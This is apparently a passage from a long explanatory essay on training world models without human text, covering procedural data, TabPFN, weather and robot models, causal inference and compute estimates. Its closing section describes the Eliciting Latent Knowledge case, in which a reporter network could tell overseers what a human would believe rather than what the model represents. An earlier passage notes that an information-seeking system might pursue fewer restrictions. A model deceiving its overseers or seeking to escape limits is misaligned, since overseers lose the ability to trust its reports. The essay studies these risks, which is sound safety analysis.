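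*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One such rule is that every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right place. To predict the closing brackets, a model has to track which brackets are still open. English requires similar tracking, since a writer who begins with "the keys to the cabinet" has to remember that "keys" is plural when choosing between "is" and "are". *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extended the approach to a wider range of simple algorithms.

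In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of grids. Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, and each cell is in one of ten states. A small network with random weights determines a cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Every sequence has a new rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. Lee and colleagues kept only the sequences that a standard compression program couldn't shrink to half their size, which removed the most repetitive ones.

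The next table shows how much each warm-up reduced the training needed to reach the same score. Tokens are the short pieces a program cuts text into.

| Warm-up data | Largest model | Training that followed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal languages | 1 billion parameters | About 1.6 billion tokens of text | 33% |
| Formal languages and simple algorithms | 1.3 billion | Web text, code or informal mathematics | 45% for text, 33% for code, 14% for mathematics |
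| Cellular automata | 3 billion | 4 to 98 billion tokens of web text, code or mathematics | Roughly 23% to 38% |

The warm-up in *Procedural Pretraining* made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data, and the one using cellular automata had 164 million tokens. Those 164 million tokens prepared a model better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text did. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts on text spends its early training on shallow patterns, such as which words tend to appear together, while a model that starts on automata has to infer the rule behind each one.

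Some evidence supports this explanation. When the researchers reset the model's attention layers, which connect each position in a sequence with earlier ones, after the warm-up, much of the benefit disappeared. Resetting certain other parts made no difference for code and helped for web text. Hu and colleagues likewise found that attention components formed during training on formal languages remained crucial when the model handled English grammar. The models seem to keep a general ability to find relevant earlier information, but little of the content they trained on.

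The effect on finished models is modest. After training on the automata, a model with 1.6 billion parameters solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 36.6% without that training.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain after a full-length training run. In October 2026, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the warm-up data, keeping the versions that helped most. Their best programs reached the same score as hand-written ones with 9% to 33% fewer steps of later training. But the lead over the alternatives shrank greatly between 2,000 and 20,000 steps of that training. A badly chosen warm-up also did harm. On three of the four datasets, a network with no warm-up scored slightly better than one that had trained on the generators from *Procedural Pretraining*.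 These were tiny models, with 0.69 million parameters, and their warm-up was much longer than the brief one in the original experiments. (Since a language model wrote the winning programs, their output isn't strictly procedural data, even though the rules forbade English words.)

Lee and colleagues' results on scale are more encouraging. On one collection of web text, the speed-up grew from 1.3 times with a 1.6-billion-parameter model to 1.6 times with a 3-billion-parameter model. Still, 98 billion tokens is a small fraction of the trillions used to train a leading model.

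All these models later trained on human data. Even the largest reduction in the table leaves 55% of the text, and the method doesn't single out text such as ransom notes for removal. Lee and colleagues hope that developers will eventually do all of the pretraining on artificial data, then teach the meanings of words with a small, carefully chosen collection of text. People could check such a collection far more thoroughly than the web. But no experiment has yet shown that so little text would be enough for a capable model.

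### Synthetic tables and real patients

TabPFN, a program that makes predictions from tables, shows how much a program can learn from artificial data when the task is narrow. Given a table of patients with their ages, test results and diagnoses, it predicts a new patient's diagnosis. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Nature* in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Its default version was trained only on synthetic tables, according to *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations*, which applied it to real measurements of molecules that silence genes.

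To make a training table, the designers' program draws a random network of causes and effects and runs it with some random noise to fill in the rows. It then hides some of the answers, and TabPFN learns to predict them from the rest of the table. Once training is over, TabPFN can take in a real table and make its predictions in a single pass, with no further adjustment of its weights. *From keypoints to classifications*, which used TabPFN to screen people for poor posture, gives the quantity it approximates:

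p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

D is the real table, x is the new patient's data, y is the diagnosis, and φ is a mechanism that might have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all the mechanisms. It gives more weight to those that make the table more probable, through p(D | φ), and to those that the designers' program draws more often, through p(φ). Solomonoff's method has the same form, with programs in place of mechanisms.

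Suppose the designers' program makes only two kinds of table. In nine out of ten, a drug's effect rises steadily with the dose, and in the rest it jumps at some threshold. A hospital supplies real results that are 20 times more likely under a threshold than under a steady rise. The odds of a threshold become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If the drug helps at medium doses and harms at high ones, neither kind of table fits, but a network trained on these tables would still treat the results as one or the other.

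TabPFN could train without real tables because its designers already had good ideas about how tables arise. Those ideas came from people's experience with real data, and the designers built them into the program that generated its training tables. Bloem notes that many researchers think such networks work only if their designers tune these assumptions carefully to the intended use.

The assumptions seem good. *From keypoints to classifications* reports that TabPFN outperforms a standard family of methods based on decision trees. But the advantage may not extend to every field. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, and the main finding of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* is in its title.

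TabPFN is an encouraging precedent for Bengio and colleagues, who also want to train a network to approximate the posterior from a stated prior. But a table of patients covers much less than the world does, and the designers of a world model would need good assumptions about nearly everything. TabPFN also still needs the real table when it makes a prediction, because without the rows for actual patients it cannot determine whether a high value in the third column is a good or bad sign.

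### How a short program can teach anything

Information theory seems to imply that training on data with no human author should not work. A basic result is that no computation on a signal can add information to it. Kolmogorov complexity, another measure of information, leads to a similar conclusion. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence, so if a 500-bit program prints a trillion symbols, the symbols contain at most about 500 bits of information. It is hard to see why a network should need to train on all of them.

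Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem to both measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing from the trillion symbols because it could work them all out from the program, which real learners can't do. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. A player with unlimited computing power would need only that page, but a human player can learn a lot from a book of endgames, even though everything in it follows from the rules. AlphaZero could learn from its own games for the same reason.

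The researchers introduce a measure called *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It excludes whatever looks random to that observer. A short pseudorandom number generator can also print a trillion symbols, but a network would learn almost nothing from them because it couldn't find the pattern. The length of a program therefore doesn't determine how much a network can learn from its output.

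The output of cellular automata is a good example of data that teaches a lot. In the Game of Life, the best-known automaton, a simple rule for single cells produces "gliders", small shapes that travel across the grid and sometimes collide. A network too small to compute every cell over many steps can still predict a good deal by learning how gliders move.

Cowsik and colleagues estimated the epiplexity of their generator's output by training a fresh learner on it and adding up how far the learner's penalty was above its final level throughout training. The total is low for noise, because the penalty never falls much, and for an easy pattern, because the penalty falls at once. The total rose as self-play went on, and learners trained on the later output also predicted real text, images and audio better. Computation can therefore replace some data, at least in small models.

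### Which world is ours

Epiplexity explains how a learner can discover the consequences of a program, but the program still can't supply facts that nobody put into it. If the capital of France were Lyon, a program that generates automata would print exactly the same grids, so no learner could use them to tell whether the capital is Paris or Lyon, however much it computed.

Cowsik and colleagues call such facts *contingent information*, and distinguish them from *universal structure*, the patterns that many different sources of data share. They suggest that a model's penalty depends on both:

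L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. A, B, C and the exponents are constants. More self-play increases D_u, which reduces the last term, but it does not change the term with D_c. The formula is a proposed explanation for the shape of their curves, and nobody has measured D_c and D_u separately. The distinction between contingent information and universal structure is sound, though, and they accept that facts about a particular world have to come from that world.

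The universal side covers a lot, including copying, nesting, working out a rule from a few examples, running a computer program correctly, and presumably all of pure mathematics. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer with 59.5 million parameters that trained on step-by-step records of random programs. Using a system for managing its limited memory, it then ran programs that people had written, including ones for binary multiplication and logic puzzles. It made no errors, even when the record was up to 60 times longer than any in its training. It didn't need to train on useful programs, because the rules for running a program are the same whether or not the program is useful.

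Procedural data might teach a network to expect simple physical laws, but it can't show which simple law is true. Stating that gravity weakens with the square of the distance takes about as many bits as stating that it weakens with the cube, so a predictor with no observations of the physical world would assign the two laws about equal probability. Only evidence such as the motion of the planets could show which is true.

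Facts about people are even harder to infer from procedural data alone. The shortest program that describes a human society must be enormously long, so its prior weight is practically zero, and nearly all the information needed to identify it has to come from observations. A system trained ideally on procedural data might learn about payroll clerks very quickly once it had some evidence, but until then it would have no reason to think they existed.

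## Can measurements alone show how the world works?

Procedural data alone gives a network no evidence about which world it is in. Measurements from instruments can supply that evidence, and temperature or air-pressure readings contain no arguments or lies for a network to imitate. Training a world model on measurements, without any writing, might therefore be one way to resolve the dilemma.

### The weather

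Weather forecasting is the best case for learning how the world works from measurements alone. Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains none of these equations and instead learned to forecast from 39 years of global weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. It then repeats this step, using its own predictions as input, until it reaches ten days ahead.

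GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 comparisons covering different quantities, altitudes and lead times. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single chip. ECMWF has since built its own learned model, AIFS, which it runs alongside the physics-based one. When AIFS went into regular service in February 2025, ECMWF reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. The physics-based model still uses a finer grid, with points about 9 km apart, compared with roughly 30 km for AIFS.

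But these networks didn't learn from instruments alone. Weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites leave large gaps, especially over the oceans and in earlier decades. To fill them, ECMWF runs a physics-based program forward for a few hours, compares the result with the readings from those hours, and adjusts the starting conditions until the two agree as closely as possible. This produces a *reanalysis*, a complete hourly history of the atmosphere. GraphCast trained on one called ERA5. ERA5's temperature for a point eight kilometres above an empty stretch of the Pacific one night in 1985 comes largely from the program's calculation. GraphCast therefore learned partly from the output of equations that people had written. AIFS also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that the physics-based system helped produce.

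A reanalysis contains no characters, so it meets grade (c) for practical purposes. But it is produced using equations that people wrote, so GraphCast's success doesn't prove that raw readings are enough. Researchers at ECMWF have tested that more directly with GraphDOP, a network that learns only from observations, with no reanalysis at any stage, and they reported useful forecasts up to about five days ahead. A network can evidently learn a lot about the atmosphere without those equations, though the best forecasts from learned models still depend on them.

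Networks like these are less reliable when the weather is unlike anything in the records. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues at the University of Chicago removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from the training data of one such network, FourCastNet, and retrained it. It then badly underestimated Category 5 storms. The equations of physics, by contrast, apply to storms of any strength.

### Video and robot arms

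Cameras cover far more of the world than weather stations do. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system trained on over a million hours of internet video. During training, a program hides patches of a clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers that a slowly changing copy of the encoder produces for the hidden patches. V-JEPA 2 never has to redraw the picture, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of every blade of grass. MuZero can also ignore such details, but it had a reward to determine which details mattered, and V-JEPA 2 did not.

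The system learned something about people from this. In one test, it was given videos filmed from cooks' point of view and had to predict what the cook would do one second later, choosing from 3,568 possible actions such as "wash sink". Averaged across actions, its top five predictions included the right answer about 40% of the time, compared with about 28% for the best earlier system. The researchers had to train a small additional network on labelled examples to turn the encoder's numbers into named actions. The system's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead, and a cook reaching for a tap is much easier to predict than a payroll clerk reading an unusual email.

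After this stage, V-JEPA 2 could fill in the missing parts of a video, but its predictions didn't directly account for the effects of an agent's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained another network on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings that included the gripper's position at every moment. The network learned to predict how the scene would change after a given movement.

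To use the world model, someone supplies a picture of the desired result. A search program tries hundreds of random movements in the model, keeps those whose predicted outcomes come closest to the picture, and tries new ones similar to them. The arm makes the best movement the program has found, and the search starts again. The world model trained without any reward, so only the picture specifies the goal.

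The arms were in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They always reached the right position, but handling objects was harder. In 20 attempts at each task, they grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25% of the time. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, which is odd because that task includes grasping the cup. The researchers gave the system extra pictures of the intermediate steps for that task, which may have helped, but with only 20 attempts the difference could also be chance.

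*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., October 2026) scaled up this approach. It took its encoder from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) and used recordings from 12 kinds of robot to train the network that predicts the effects of actions.

| | V-JEPA 2 | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with robot actions | Under 62 hours | 6,692 hours |
| Size of the action model | 300 million parameters | 8 billion |
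| Pictures supplied for pick-and-place | 3 | 1 |
| Success at grasping | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% |
| Success at lifting | Not tested | 50% |
| Success at pick-and-place | 80% (cup), 65% (box) | 27% |

In the last row, RoboJEPA had only a picture of the final result and had to work out for itself that it should pick the object up first, so its result there doesn't mean that it is worse. Larger models did better. In simulated kitchens, skills appeared in a consistent order. Models could control the arm after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, steer it round an obstacle after 10²¹ to 10²², and push an object towards a target only after about 10²². On the real robot, models with fewer than two billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying.

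As computing power increased, RoboJEPA's prediction error fell according to a formula that let the researchers forecast the accuracy of their largest models from that of smaller ones. The formula also suggests that the largest models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with this training and data. Better results may require more recordings of robots, which are scarce and expensive to collect.

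How free this is of human-generated data depends on the video. Footage from a camera pointed at an uninhabited forest would meet grade (c), but V-JEPA 2's footage doesn't meet even grade (b), because people filmed and edited it to show something. Nearly a third of its training clips came from a collection of YouTube tutorials, and someone who films how to change a tyre is communicating as much as someone who writes the instructions down. On a strict reading, the robot recordings don't meet even grade (a), because people steered the arms by remote control. However, the model learned what each movement did rather than which movements to copy.

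### Predicting planets without gravity

All these systems were judged by their predictions. A network could predict well and still be wrong about how the world works, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed an experiment to find out whether this happens. They chose planetary orbits because the history of astronomy offers a clear comparison. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

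F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

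They then trained the network a little more on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. If the network had been using something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples. When it was given the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

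The network couldn't be expected to learn everything in Newton's formula from orbits, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two force values from every system in the test, which left distance as the only thing that varied. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law. The five strange formulas are a search program's summaries of bad predictions and may not correspond to anything the network computes, but the network clearly wasn't using the force law.

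The same paper gives a simpler example. The researchers trained networks on records of the board game Othello, and the moves the networks predicted were nearly always legal. But when they trained one network further to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some of the pieces wrong. Its incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The original training rewarded the network only for predicting the next move, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards that have the same legal moves.

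In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found out more about what goes wrong when a network models the planets. One problem was that Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and had to learn that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

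A network that could look back over 100 positions learned Kepler's model. Its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. A network limited to two positions learned Newton's. Two positions are enough for Newton because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (acceleration × Δt²).

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. With so little history the network couldn't fit an ellipse, so it had to calculate the pull of gravity.

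The Newtonian network made worse predictions because it relied on two points, too few to average out the noise as fitting a curve to 100 points does. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one without the law of gravity.

Liu and colleagues got the better explanation by building in the assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past, which they knew from Newton's work. Two positions were enough to determine the sun's pull because every sun in their data had the same mass. If the masses had varied, the model would have needed three. A scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know in advance how much history the model should use, or which internal quantities to look for afterwards.

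It only matters which model is right when something disturbs the orbit. If a spacecraft pushed a small asteroid, a program that continued the old ellipse would predict the wrong path, while one that used forces could calculate the new one. Weather networks rarely face this problem because nobody can move the jet stream, so forecasters only need to predict what the atmosphere will do on its own. But a system that checks the actions of AI agents has to predict the effects of those actions.

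### Two lamps

The critic who posed the dilemma also objected that Scientist AI could not learn cause and effect from observation alone. The argument comes from causal inference, a field associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The critic wrote that a learner can't work out the correct causal model without causal assumptions or the ability to act, however much data it has.

A small example shows why. Suppose a camera films two lamps, X and Y, in a building across the street. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time:

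| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 45% | 5% |
| X off | 5% | 45% |

Perhaps someone switches X on and off at random, and a faulty cable makes Y copy it nine times in ten. Or perhaps someone controls Y, and X copies it. Both arrangements produce exactly this table, so P(D | h) in Bayes' rule is the same for both hypotheses and cancels out when we compare them. If they seemed equally likely before filming, they will still seem equally likely after a million nights of it. A preference for simple theories doesn't help either, because both are equally long.

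An *intervention*, which means setting a variable instead of just observing it, can show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose an investigator disconnects X from whatever controls it and turns X on. If X causes Y, then Y will be on with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, turning X on has no effect on Y, and the probability stays at 0.5. Pearl's notation for this probability is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where 1 means on. The "do" distinguishes it from P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability that Y is on when X is observed to be on, which is 0.9 in both cases. If the investigator repeats the intervention ten times and Y comes on nine times, the odds that X causes Y become about 40 to 1.

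The critic saw a tension here in Bengio's plan. It aims at theories of cause and effect but trains on conditional probabilities, which only describe how things occur together. The tension is real, but it doesn't make the system dishonest. An ideal Bayesian predictor that gave the two arrangements equal probability would give a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, that Y would come on if someone turned X on. That figure fairly reflects its uncertainty, and more data from the camera wouldn't improve it. The objection is therefore mainly about how useful such a predictor could be.

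Distinguishing causation from correlation would matter a good deal for checking an AI agent's actions. In a company's records, an email with new bank details for an employee nearly always follows a request from that employee, and the right person gets paid. A system that had learned only the correlation between such emails and correct payments would also rate an email as safe when an AI agent decides to send it without a request, even though the request is what made the earlier emails safe.

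Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that copes well enough with changes to its surroundings must have learned a causal model of them, however its developers trained it. The lamps illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose an experimenter turns X on by hand, then offers the agent a choice between 70p for certain and £1 if Y is on. The bet is worth 90p on average if X causes Y, and 50p if Y causes X. An agent that always chooses correctly must take the bet in one building and refuse it in the other, so its choices reveal which way the cable runs. By changing the certain payment, the experimenter could also find the probability the agent assigns to Y being on.

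The theorem has some demanding assumptions:

- The agent's choice must not affect the things that determine its payoff. Betting on a lamp satisfies this, but steering a robot doesn't.
- The best choice must change with the circumstances, since otherwise a fixed habit would be enough.
- The agent must choose almost perfectly after every one of a very wide range of interventions.

If the agent makes small mistakes, its choices reveal only an approximate causal model. An agent that copes with just a few kinds of change might know only a few causal relationships. The theorem supports the critic's view that a good scientist needs causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the agent must gain it by acting.

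### Learning about causes second-hand

Some causal assumptions are easy to accept. One reader replied to the critic that causes generally come before their effects, so if X always changes a tenth of a second before Y in the film, Y isn't controlling X. The critic answered that this doesn't help a learner much. A hidden timer might still switch on X and then Y, in which case turning X on by hand would do nothing to Y. Many records are also too coarse to show the order of events. For example, a table of patients' yearly check-ups won't show whether poor sleep came before low mood.

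A third variable can sometimes show which way causation runs, without any information about time. Suppose two lamps go on and off independently of each other, and a bell in the building tends to ring when either of them is on. The bell can't be switching the lamps on, because then they would tend to come on together. So the lamps must affect the bell. This reasoning assumes that there are no hidden causes and that no two effects happen to cancel exactly. Statisticians have used assumptions like these to build methods for finding causes in large tables of data, but the conclusions can be wrong if the assumptions are false.

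The same reader suggested another, much more powerful assumption, that people are usually right when they describe causes. Millions of sentences report that a switch turns on a lamp or that a drug lowers blood pressure, often because somebody tried it. The critic was too harsh in objecting that a system relying on these sentences would only be indexing knowledge and wouldn't be a scientist. Human scientists also get most of their causal knowledge from reading, and combining known causes can lead to new predictions. But a system trained without human text has no such sentences to read.

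A learner can also study the records of other people's experiments. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each patient gets a drug, nothing about the patient can influence the choice. The difference between the two groups then shows the effect of giving the drug, even to someone who only reads the results later. But the learner also needs to know that the researcher used a coin. The same numbers could have come from doctors who gave the drug to their sickest patients, and then a useful drug might appear to kill people.

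The robot recordings work in a similar way. V-JEPA 2 learned how scenes tend to change from a million hours of internet video, and learned which changes the arm could cause from 62 hours of recorded movements. These recordings are less informative than random movements would be, because the operators chose their movements based on what they saw. For example, people rarely close a gripper on empty air, so the model has few examples of what happens when they do.

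Reading about experiments can even teach a system to run its own. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that changed the variables in a small artificial system to see what they affected, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during training. When allowed to act in new systems, the agents also experimented, and they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Explanations in words helped in a harder setting with images. A language model also applied such a strategy after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

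This answers the strongest version of the critic's claim, because an agent can learn how to discover causes without interacting with anything. But these agents still had to act at the end to find out how a particular system worked. Lampinen and colleagues also used simplified environments, and they expect learning by acting to generally work better. The training data contained an expert's behaviour and, in some experiments, explanations in language, so the method is of limited use to anyone who wants to avoid demonstrations and text.

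### The price of experimenting

A learner without human data therefore has to run its own experiments or use records of someone else's. A simulator contains only the causes that its programmers put in, so a learner that runs its own experiments must act in the real world to learn about it. But Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to have no goals to act on.

Acting doesn't strictly require goals. A robot arm could choose its movements at random, with no reward, and the randomness would make its data especially good evidence about causes. But it would learn slowly, and might go for days without picking up a cup. A system that chose its experiments for what they would teach it could learn much faster, but it would then have the goal of gaining information, which might give it reasons to seek better equipment, more time and fewer restrictions.

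People could run the experiments for Scientist AI. The system could propose a test, a laboratory could decide whether it was safe, and the system could learn from the result. The system would then have no direct control over the experiments, but its progress would depend on human effort and on people's records of what they did. Even random trials are hard to justify when the subjects are people. For example, nobody would let a half-trained system send random emails to payroll departments to learn which ones the clerks believed.

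## What does the human record supply that is hard to replace?

Training without human text keeps a system from learning to imitate liars, but it also withholds the results of experiments that people have already run. Text is also an easy source of facts about particular people and events, and it teaches a model the language people will use to question it. A system trained without text would lack all of this unless it could get it some other way.

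### Facts that survive only in writing

The Greek historian Herodotus describes a battle between the Lydians and the Medes in which day suddenly turned into night, and both sides stopped fighting and made peace. Astronomers can calculate that a solar eclipse, probably the one he meant, crossed what is now Turkey on 28 May 585 BC. A system that had learned mechanics from observations could also calculate the eclipse, but not the battle, which we know about because somebody wrote about it.

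Physical remains fill some of the gaps. Tree rings show old droughts, ice cores contain ash from eruptions, and DNA from bones shows who was related to whom. A system could learn a good deal of history from this evidence alone, but it would miss many details. At Pompeii, for example, remains of autumn fruit made archaeologists doubt the traditional date for the eruption of Vesuvius, 24 August AD 79, which comes from copies of a letter by Pliny the Younger. The best evidence for a particular later date is also writing, a charcoal note dated mid-October that archaeologists found on a wall in 2018.

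A patient's history raises the same problem. A scan may show a scar on a woman's heart, but not that she stopped taking her tablets last winter because they made her dizzy. She told her doctor, who wrote it down. Hospitals could in principle replace such notes with sensors that patients wore all the time. But patients would have to agree, and the recordings would be full of people, so they would fail grade (c). The recordings would also miss everything that happened before the patient began wearing the sensors, which for a woman who is now 60 would be 60 years.

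Some facts consist of text, such as the terms of a treaty, a will, a law or a company rule. If an AI agent tries to change an employee's bank details, a system checking the agent may need to determine whether the company's rules require a phone call first. If the system inferred the rules by watching payroll clerks, it would learn their habits instead, so if they usually skip the call, it would learn that no call is needed.

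Much factual writing contains hardly any characters. A table of treaties and dates fails grade (b), but a developer who worried only about malicious characters could keep it, because it has none. The facts also don't have to be in the training data. TabPFN takes in a real table only when it makes a prediction, and a world model could look up a treaty in the same way, provided it could read.

### The price of rediscovery

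Unlike historical dates, most discoveries could be made again because the evidence for them is still available. A system with a microscope could rediscover that germs cause disease. The value of the human record of discoveries therefore depends on how much work it would take to repeat them.

The most daunting estimate comes from evolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when human-level AI might arrive, which the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed in *Biological Anchors*. One of her methods assumes that training such an AI would take about as much computation as all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra takes the typical animal to be something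 like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations a second, and assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

Human brains add little to the total. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, together compute about as much as the worms, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of that time.

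The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures. The ratio is

10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴,

so matching evolution would take 200 trillion training runs the size of Grok 4's. Newer models have probably used more computation. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026, which would still leave a factor of nearly 80 trillion.

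This gap is very large, even at the rate computing power is growing. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations about 20 years after Grok 4. But the total computing power of all AI chips sold has been growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. At the slower rate, it would take about 36 years. Energy is an even bigger obstacle. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 700 watts, so with chips like these, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the world would use in 100 million years at today's rate.

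Cotra thought this much computation would probably be unnecessary, and gave the evolution estimate only a 10% weight in her forecast. Natural selection is an inefficient search because mutations are random, a well-adapted worm may die through bad luck, and population size depends on the food supply, not on how many animals an efficient search would need. Training a neural network is much more direct because the program calculates which way to adjust each number in the network to reduce the error.

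AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, shows how much difference this can make. Its training took about 10²³ operations, which Cotra's worms would have performed in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. But AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games, so some of its efficiency came from help that a human-free system wouldn't have.

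Children learn even more efficiently. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, one five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4. But children start with brains that evolution has already shaped, and they grow up among people who talk to them.

The estimate could also be too low. Sempere points out that it includes the animals' neurons but not the world around them. A worm's neurons respond to soil, food and other worms, so a program that reran evolution would have to simulate those too, as AlphaGo's training had to keep track of the Go board. The extra computation depends on how much detail the animals need. Sempere estimates that Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second. Running one copy for the whole of evolution would add 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible beside the 10⁴¹ for the brains. If every worm needed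 its own copy, the copies would take 50 million times as many operations as the brains, for a total of about 5 × 10⁴⁸.

In the comments on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”*, one reader doubts that the worms matter much and suggests something like one graphics card for each human-sized creature. For ten billion creatures, that would take about as much computation as simulating the brains. The same reader wouldn't be surprised if clever programming made the simulation need a million times less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose dispute with Cotra is the subject of the Astral Codex Ten review, doubts that biology is any guide, because designed machines use resources so differently from evolved ones. Given this much disagreement, the figure of 10⁴¹ is mainly evidence that copying evolution by brute force is infeasible for now. It is of little use for estimating how much computation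 a better method would need.

For knowledge, all the thinking people have ever done is a better comparison than evolution. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but knew no chemistry, so even a perfect rerun of evolution might end with intelligent animals that had yet to discover it. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each person performed 10²⁴ operations, the total would be about 10³⁵, which is a millionth of the evolution estimate but more than 200 million times the number used to train Grok 4.

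This figure overstates the thinking behind our discoveries, since many people died young and most thought was about other things. But it leaves out the experiments. Louis Pasteur had to wait to see whether anything grew in his flasks of broth, however hard he thought about them. A trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks takes years because researchers have to wait to see which patients have one. AlphaZero, by contrast, could rediscover the common chess openings in hours because its chips played thousands of games at once.

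Developers could give an AI some discoveries without any prose, such as the laws of physics or the coordinates of protein structures. But a lot of practical knowledge exists mainly in sentences, such as how to tell that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest, or why a bridge design that looks sound tends to fail in cold weather.

### Asking a model that never learned to speak

If a developer somehow trained an excellent world model on sensor readings alone, its inputs and outputs would be numbers. To use it as a scientist or as a check on other AI systems, people would need to ask it questions such as "Will this hurt anyone?" and understand the answers.

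One way to give such a system words is to add them after training. V-JEPA 2 does this with a small network that turns the system's internal numbers into names for a cook's actions. This works for taps and sinks because people can look at a video and label it correctly. It is harder when people can't tell what the right label is.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A network has learned to predict the camera's future video from the actions of the vault's machinery, and a planning program searches for actions that lead to videos in which the diamond looks safe. But a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and take the real one. To predict the later video correctly, the network may need to represent internally that the picture is there, while a person watching the video would see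 only a diamond.

The natural remedy is to train a "reporter", a second network that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions about the vault. People supply the correct answers where they know them. But a reporter would pass this training whether it translates what the predictor's internal numbers represent or works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

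| What happened | Translator: is the diamond there? | Imitator of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | No | No |
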